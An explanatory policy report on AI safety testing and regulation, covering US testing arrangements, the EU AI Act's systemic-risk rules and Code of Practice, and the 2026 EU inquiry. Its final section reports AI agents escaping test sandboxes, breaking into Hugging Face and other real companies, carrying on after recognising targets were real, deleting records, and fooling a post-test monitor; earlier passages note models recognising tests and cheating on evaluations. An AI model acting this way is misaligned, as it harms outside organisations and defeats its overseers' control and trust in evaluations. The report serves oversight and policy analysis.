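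The framework also leaves out some of the models the government worries about. Companies can submit closed models for review, but the framework does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A Chinese developer also has little reason to seek the US government's goodwill. Kimi K3 would therefore fall outside the framework, although government testers found that it could attack weakly defended networks.

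### Why a good result may not be reassuring

Companies can refuse access, which matters most for their newest models. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that neither company would give AISI new models to test. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. OpenAI's refusal was either temporary or partial, because AISI's December results include GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled, which would be difficult to arrange without the company's help. Under a voluntary system, a company may cooperate again after a refusal, but testers can't count on it.

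Deadlines limit what testers can learn. A month is long enough to run a simulated network attack many times but much too short for a laboratory trial like the one Anthropic supported on biological weapons. France's institute advises testers with little time to start from the decision their work will inform, and to run quick tests first to find out what deserves a closer look.

Some secrecy is sensible. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about methods, but would withhold sensitive test material on weapons and hacking, which could help criminals or end up in a model's training data. The American benchmark is classified and the rules governing it are unpublished, so outsiders can't judge whether its threshold is reasonable or whether the NSA applies it equally to rival companies.

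Models can recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledges this limit on its own alignment results. Models also cheat, which can make them look more capable than they are. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations and treats the number of cases it detected as a minimum, because its monitor may have missed some.

### Can one government's test serve other countries?

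Most countries are not members of the network. Kenya is the only African member, and there are none from Latin America. British or American tests are useful to countries outside the network when the danger is similar everywhere. A model that can take over a poorly defended computer network in London can probably do the same in Lima, and a hospital with old software and no security staff resembles AISI's simulated network more closely than a large bank does.

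The results transfer less well when they depend on language or local use. Singapore's institute recommends testing the whole system people will use, in realistic conditions, rather than only the underlying model. A health ministry in Bolivia cannot learn from a British test of a model's hacking ability whether a medical chatbot built on that model gives safe advice in Quechua.

The government that tests a model also has its own priorities. American agencies share their classified assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the executive order makes no provision for sharing them with foreign ministries. Conner considers it an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

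The June directive gave other countries a practical reason to worry, because their users lost two models for 19 days through a decision in Washington that their governments had no part in. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) argues that the episode strengthened existing ambitions for "AI sovereignty", meaning control over the AI a country relies on. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that AI companies still set the terms of access case by case, while governments try to regain some control.

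In 2026 AISI agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety. AISI also publishes its testing software and dozens of ready-made evaluations for free, so a country without an institute can start small. A few engineers could run the evaluations on a model already on sale, but they would need an invitation from the company to examine one before release.

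## The European Union's rules for models with systemic risk

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can require a provider to give it access to a model for examination. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that refuse.

The duties enforced under this power took effect a year earlier, on 2 August 2025. They apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. Providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

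In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk uses of AI, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that it did not delay enforcement for general-purpose models. According to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), it also banned AI systems that make sexually explicit images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026.

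### Which models the rules cover

As a rough guide, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A chess program does not count, however much computing went into it, because it can do only one thing.

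Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how the model works, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. Free and open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that hold them against attack.

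The EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this stricter class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Engineers commonly estimate the number like this:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token of text, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about

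6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is 20% above the threshold. The table compares this model with three other invented ones.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Further training and private synthetic data | Total operations | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 10 trillion | None | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | None | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
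| 100 billion | 20 trillion | None | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 150 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The model with 150 billion parameters crosses the threshold only because the provider must count nearly all the computing that improves a model, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic (machine-made) training data. If a provider generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computing for all 100. It can leave out the computing used for testing and red-teaming, which do not make the model more capable, and for generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain.

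The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability. It chose this measure because providers can estimate it fairly easily and it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law if technical progress makes it outdated.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

Article 52 of the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The provider can learn this before training starts, because it reserves computing capacity in advance and can estimate the total. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the calculation. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold still has to keep track of the total, since any later training it does counts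 towards the same model.

If the provider of the 200-billion-parameter model believes the model will be much weaker than the leading ones, it can argue this in its notification, using benchmark results, or forecasts if training has not finished. The burden of proof is on the provider. It cannot argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage a systemic risk, not as a reason to reclassify the model. The extra duties still apply while the Commission considers the case.

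Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. As the leading models improve, a provider whose model is just above the threshold should find it easier to persuade the Commission.

The European Commission's criteria for designating a model below the threshold include its test results, its number of users, how easily its use can grow and what tools it can operate, according to a Commission summary. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission adds that autonomy and tool use can be decisive. The model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens could therefore be placed in the stricter class if it became the basis of a popular agent.

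A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model that has crossed the threshold, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

### The Code of Practice

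The Act describes the extra duties in general terms, and the voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and a board of member states' representatives confirmed that providers can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

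The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and a third on safety and security for models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the third chapter's requirements and covers similar dangers to the two international scientific assessments, which Bengio also helped lead.

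The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarises the chapter's ten commitments. Signatories write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. They must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model and at least two weeks before the model's release. They assess the model's risks before release, reduce them if necessary and report the results. They then monitor the model for as long as it is on the market.

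### Four risks that every signatory must assess

| Risk | What the provider has to consider |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much more harmful |
| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | Whether the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure |
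| Harmful manipulation | Whether someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

Anthropic's own policy leaves out cyberattacks, and OpenAI's leaves out persuasion. Both companies signed the Code, so the frameworks they submit to the AI Office have to cover both risks anyway.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They start with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples to consider, including harm to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. Each company then decides which of these risks are systemic for its model. It considers whether a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at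 scale. A risk that develops quickly or is hard to reverse is more likely to qualify.

This gives companies considerable discretion. If a chatbot sometimes encourages users to harm themselves, its provider could argue that older and weaker models do the same, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. The provider could then leave the problem out of its systemic risk assessment, however many people use the product, although it could not leave out any of the four specified risks.

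In March 2025, while experts were still drafting the Code, two of the politicians who negotiated the Act urged the Commission to reject any version that did not protect society against systemic risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy (Benifei and Artigas, 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*). The final text names all of these concerns, but for fundamental rights and most threats to democracy, it lets the company decide whether its model poses a systemic risk.

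### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

For each systemic risk, the provider must define measurable "tiers", which work like capability thresholds. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

In an invented example, a provider sets three tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can solve expert hacking exercises, Tier 2 if it can take over a small network without defenders, and Tier 3 if it can take over a well-defended network in at least 20% of attempts. The provider's new model reaches Tier 2 and takes over the well-defended network in 14% of attempts. As a safety margin, the provider applies the Tier 3 safeguards from 10%, so it has to treat the model as if it had reached Tier 3.

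The Code requires a safety margin but does not say how large it should be. The company must also test at least as skilfully as likely attackers, and use methods that make it harder for a model to hide its abilities. It then estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be, either as a number or as a rating such as "moderate".

Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risk acceptable. Otherwise they have to add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's promise to delay, because the Code has no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. However, the Code does not expressly prevent a company from arguing that a risk is acceptable because other models already pose it.

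The provider can largely choose its own safeguards. For security, it has to plan for insiders and for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It does not have to meet the Code's security commitment for a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

The provider must also make particular people responsible for the risks. For example, it can appoint a senior manager who supports and monitors risk management and does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this division of responsibility as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification, and offers companies a checklist.

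### Outside testers and the report to the AI Office

The Code normally requires external evaluation. Testers must be financially and managerially independent of the company, and the company must give them enough access, information and time. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most risks and methods. METR had half that time with Claude Mythos 5.1, although its review was not necessarily meant to satisfy the Code.

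One of the two exceptions lets a company skip external evaluation if it cannot find qualified testers after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In 2025 the Commission acknowledged that external testing was still developing and that different evaluators' methods might be inconsistent, so this exception could matter for some time.

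A company can also skip it if the new model is at least as safe as a reference model it knows well. The new model must not score materially higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must have no reason to expect a materially greater risk. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, provided there is no other reason to think its risk is unacceptable. This saves companies from repeating expensive tests on minor versions, but a company that misjudged the reference model's risk could repeat the mistake with the new model.

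After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent researchers free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the results by more than 30 working days. This limit would help protect researchers whose findings embarrass a company, although the company sets the criteria for choosing the researchers.

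The provider records its assessment in a Model Report, explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes the test results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also describes how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months. The provider must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office therefore has a right to evidence that METR could see only with Anthropic's permission.

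The AI Office does not approve the report before a company releases its model. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter version first and the full report up to 15 working days later, when millions of people may already be using the model.

### Reporting serious incidents

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
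| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying them out itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These deadlines also apply if the provider has good reason to suspect its model was involved. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the provider is doing about it. The provider then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report, including an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

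The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers on 1 March and the provider learns of the connection on 20 March, it has until 25 March to report the breach, more than three weeks after the attack. A provider that monitors its model poorly could therefore report much later without missing the deadline. The Code is meant to prevent this by requiring signatories to check police and media reports, incident databases and other sources, and to help users report problems.

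Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies less reluctant to report, though they may still worry about lawsuits and bad publicity.

### Who signed and what refusal changes

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. Meta has not signed at all, and the list includes none of the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

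Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) also quotes his view that this over-reach would "throttle" the development of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. Kaplan cited a petition in which more than 40 large European businesses asked for a pause in the rules.

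The Code is more detailed than the Act, which does not mention the Code's provisions on random samples of test results or its 30-day limit on delaying researchers' findings. Meta can reject those details because the Code is voluntary, but the Act still requires providers that have not signed to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They must also explain to the AI Office how their own methods satisfy the law, for example by comparing them point by point with the Code.

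The Commission warns that companies that have not signed the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine if they have kept their commitments. But signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the law.

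Civil society groups criticised the Code for nearly the opposite reason. The 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) cites a report in which Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, accuses large technology companies of using privileged access to weaken the text. Meta's refusal is consistent with this accusation, because a company can win concessions during drafting and still dislike the result.

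### The powers in force since August 2026

The AI Office can increase pressure on a provider in stages, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains:

1. It can demand documents and information, such as Model Reports and technical documentation.
2. If these are not enough, or the Commission's own Scientific Panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the provider's interface or for the source code.
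3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before evaluating a model or requiring changes, the AI Office may hold a formal discussion with the provider. If the provider offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the provider's promises legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to competition law, where a company can settle an investigation by promising to change its behaviour. This could be one of the most useful powers in the Act, since providers could otherwise revise their safety promises at will.

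*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The same maximum applies to a company that withholds information, misleads the Commission or refuses access to a model. The Commission can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach, and must first give it a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

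The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a provider's methods and ask for improvements. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as the office's "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if they are not sufficient. The office had held such discussions for a year before August 2026 and expected to continue or intensify them. It used its formal powers on 24 August, when it sent its first requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

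Beginning with discussion has advantages. A company may explain an unfamiliar test more openly to an engineer than to an investigator preparing a fine, and the AI Office can learn about a problem before the model is on sale. But the public cannot see what the AI Office asked for or what the company conceded. Christoph warns that if the discussions produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the regulator does not want a confrontation.

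### Whether the AI Office has enough people

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds. A few days before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. The two counts may refer to different dates or groups of staff.

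Both numbers are small for the task. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people, so a unit of 36 could run about 14 such studies at once if it did nothing else. The AI Office also has to read Model Reports, follow up incidents, handle complaints and keep up with new models. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

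The AI Office gets outside help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who advises it on testing. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employee who reports a suppressed test result could save investigators months of work. But part-time advisers cannot replace permanent staff who know a company's models well.

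### Should companies set their own limits?

Under the Code, the provider defines the risk tiers, judges whether its model has reached them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Two signatories could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same model while both following the Code. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, set very different thresholds for automated research. A company whose model passes its top tier can add another above it if it justifies the change to the AI Office.

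According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups, including Pour Demain, joined two members of the European Parliament and several researchers in writing to EU leaders in November 2026. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to develop the ability to check those declarations, including figures for training compute and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

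One argument for flexible rules is that the science is still weak. Nobody has enough experience of AI disasters to calculate a safe limit the way an engineer can for a bridge, and a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones today may be too easy next year. The 10²⁵ threshold shows how quickly a fixed number can become outdated. The Code instead requires companies to use "state of the art" methods, a standard that rises as research improves. It also accepts alternative methods that are at least as safe and more efficient, and reduces some paperwork for smaller companies.

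These are strong arguments for letting companies choose their tests, but much weaker ones for letting them decide how much danger the public should accept. Medicines regulators also judge each product on its own evidence, without one fixed limit for every side effect, but manufacturers do not approve their own drugs. The EU could set minimum tiers for the four specified risks and still let companies choose how to measure them. Requiring approval for every model would be a larger step, and the AI Office, with about 40 safety staff, could easily cause long delays.

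The current rules go well beyond the Seoul commitments. A company that weakens its framework has to explain the change to the AI Office, which can demand the evidence, test the model and order a recall. How much this restrains companies depends on whether the office is willing to reject a poor justification and has the staff to recognise one.

The Code is also temporary. Standards bodies are supposed to produce European standards for the same duties. A company that meets those standards will be legally presumed to comply with the Act, a benefit that following the Code does not provide. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write common specifications itself. The standards or the specifications could include shared limits for the most dangerous capabilities.

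## AI agents that broke into outside systems, and the EU inquiry

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. The agents were supposed to attack practice targets, but reached the internet and attacked real ones. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers a few days later, and the break-ins soon raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that a company is still testing.

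### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards, as AISI does in its own cyber tests. To keep the agents off the internet, OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from that group. The agents rarely gave up. They escaped the sandboxes and looked for answers at Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as models.

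The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from the technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Agents in training begin leaving each other messages on an internal service, and some reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices part of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace the activity to a security test and advise that the test need not stop |
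| 4 to 7 July | The agents' activity makes the internal service crash. OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 to 20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

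The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. The research model did most of this, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) updated its first statement to add that the agents had used four accounts on other companies' services. The company found no effect on its own customers' data.

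Hugging Face discovered the break-in and stopped it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the two companies compared the stolen credentials each had found and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

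OpenAI had missed two earlier chances to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The team that saw agents reach the internet in May had noticed the problem even earlier, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not understand its significance. OpenAI also calculated that the monitoring software it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI had been monitoring much of its other internal work, but not these tests.

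After the incident, OpenAI paused part of its training and isolated its test computers more strictly. It also began requiring monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In late August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind.

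### Anthropic's search for similar cases

Anthropic started checking its own security tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It went through the records of 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it tried to notify the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then it had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

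Irregular, which builds and runs tests for Anthropic, had left the test computers connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude therefore did not have to escape the test environment to reach outside systems. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

Each incident involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but carried on, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.
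- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. It then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it encountered was simulated. Anthropic revised this explanation on 9 September. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, adding stronger hints that the systems were real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It also wrote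 that it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs.

The September account added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic had missed it in its first search, and staff found it in August while gathering records for METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records during its attack, which the July account had not mentioned.

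Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that an earlier drive to strengthen its security overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside partners. It usually checked only a sample of the records after a test. Anthropic now uses software that can block a dangerous action during a test. It also asks outside testers to check that their sandboxes are sealed, confirm that each task has a solution, and tell the model which systems it may attack.

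Better monitoring may not catch everything. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably detected behaviour like this, but that another set, which reviews records after a test, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated.

### How long the break-ins stayed unknown

| Incident | Break-in began | Who discovered it | Developer's public disclosure | Delay |
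|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April at the earliest | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | 30 July | At least three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic, in August | 9 September | More than seven months |

Both companies published quickly after identifying the first cases, OpenAI in a day and Anthropic in six. Most of the delay came earlier, because nobody was looking at the right records. Hugging Face was large enough to have a security team that noticed the attack, but a smaller victim may depend on the AI developer to discover one.

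Other developers had similar cases. Meta confirmed that one of its models entered a real company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini did the same to three companies.

Government testers also had an incident. On 4 August AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's own tests, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access. Moving tests from companies to public bodies would therefore not remove the danger, although a public body has less reason to hide an accident.

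### One round of questions or two?

OpenAI and Anthropic each told the European Commission about their incidents privately before announcing them, according to a Commission official cited in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The official spoke on 31 July, two days before enforcement began.

Published accounts give different dates for the AI Office's next step, its first formal requests for information. Mätzler dates them to 24 August. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), published on 9 September, dates them to "this week", probably because it drew on an earlier report by the news site Euractiv.

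Virkkunen confirmed the August requests but did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them. The questions covered:

- how companies protect their models from theft, whether by people or by other AI systems
- what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations
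- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

Much of the confusion began in October, when Virkkunen spoke about the requests again. On 9 October she addressed the European Commission's Scientific Panel at a special meeting the Commission had called about loss-of-control incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she told the panel the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In a speech in Dublin five days later, she listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring. These were also the topics in August, so she was almost certainly describing the same requests.

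On the day of the Dublin speech, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article, says that the AI Office wrote to the two companies after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

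The clearest evidence of a second round of questions came from Bloomberg on 4 December. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission asked both companies in October for more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. These questions are narrower than the August ones and concern particular events.

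There were therefore probably two rounds, a general one on 24 August and one in October that went to OpenAI and Anthropic. The evidence for the second is weaker because only unnamed sources have described its contents.

Both companies have replied. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January, but the Commission had not announced any by 6 December.

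Opening proceedings would not mean the Commission had found a breach. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the procedure, which has been in force since 10 August. A company can see the Commission's file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings. The rules also protect confidential information and set time limits.

### The case for the research exemption

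Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Another exemption covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns researchers that these exemptions do not cover all their work, but a security test inside an AI company appears to be the kind of activity that Article 2(8) describes.

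Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He believes that the law's drafters did not foresee agents escaping from tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes.

The Act's definitions support him. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude any model used for research, development or prototyping before its release. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so it could argue that this was not a general-purpose model under the Act.

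A further, practical reason to protect testing is that companies might run easier tests, or publish less when something went wrong, if every accident in the tests that the AI Act requires could lead to a fine.

### The case for applying the Act

"We won't enforce in the testing phase," an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, but the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened in the Hugging Face incident, which affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

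The comparison is a good argument for having a rule, but it does not establish what the present rule means. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others, and nobody at OpenAI decided to supply the research model to Hugging Face. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well, even though it involved Hugging Face's real servers.

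The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as loss of control, covers risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Under the Code of Practice, both companies must also judge a model's risk acceptable before they continue developing it.

On this reading, the Commission would ask whether a provider that sells powerful models in the EU had properly managed the risks of developing them, and it would not have to treat the test itself as a regulated activity. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies would probably reply that Article 2(8) exempts testing from the whole Act, including Article 55.

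The answer may depend on whether the model had been released. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. The Commission can plausibly argue that a provider's duties for released models cover what it learned, or should have learned, from testing them. Its argument is much weaker for a prototype that was never deliberately released. OpenAI may therefore have the best legal defence for its prototype, which did the most harm of the models involved.

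Timing is another difficulty. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains that the break-ins happened when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. A company could object to a fine for what it did in July. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that poor practices had continued after its powers began.

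Even if the exemption applies, companies can still face action under US law, which does not depend on when a model reached the European market. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. On 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites.

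If the courts accept the broad exemption, EU oversight will be weakest when the technical danger is high, because companies often run these tests on models whose abilities they do not yet know. The EU could strengthen oversight without regulating all research, for example by requiring companies to report any test in which a model reaches someone else's system.

### What voluntary disclosure achieved

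OpenAI's announcement led directly to Anthropic's search, through which at least two organisations learned of intrusions they had missed. No regulator ordered either company to publish. Their reports include embarrassing facts, such as OpenAI's decision not to stop the test in June, and enough technical detail for other developers to check their own sandboxes. Anthropic released the full record of the Mythos 5 attack so that outside researchers could test its conclusions.

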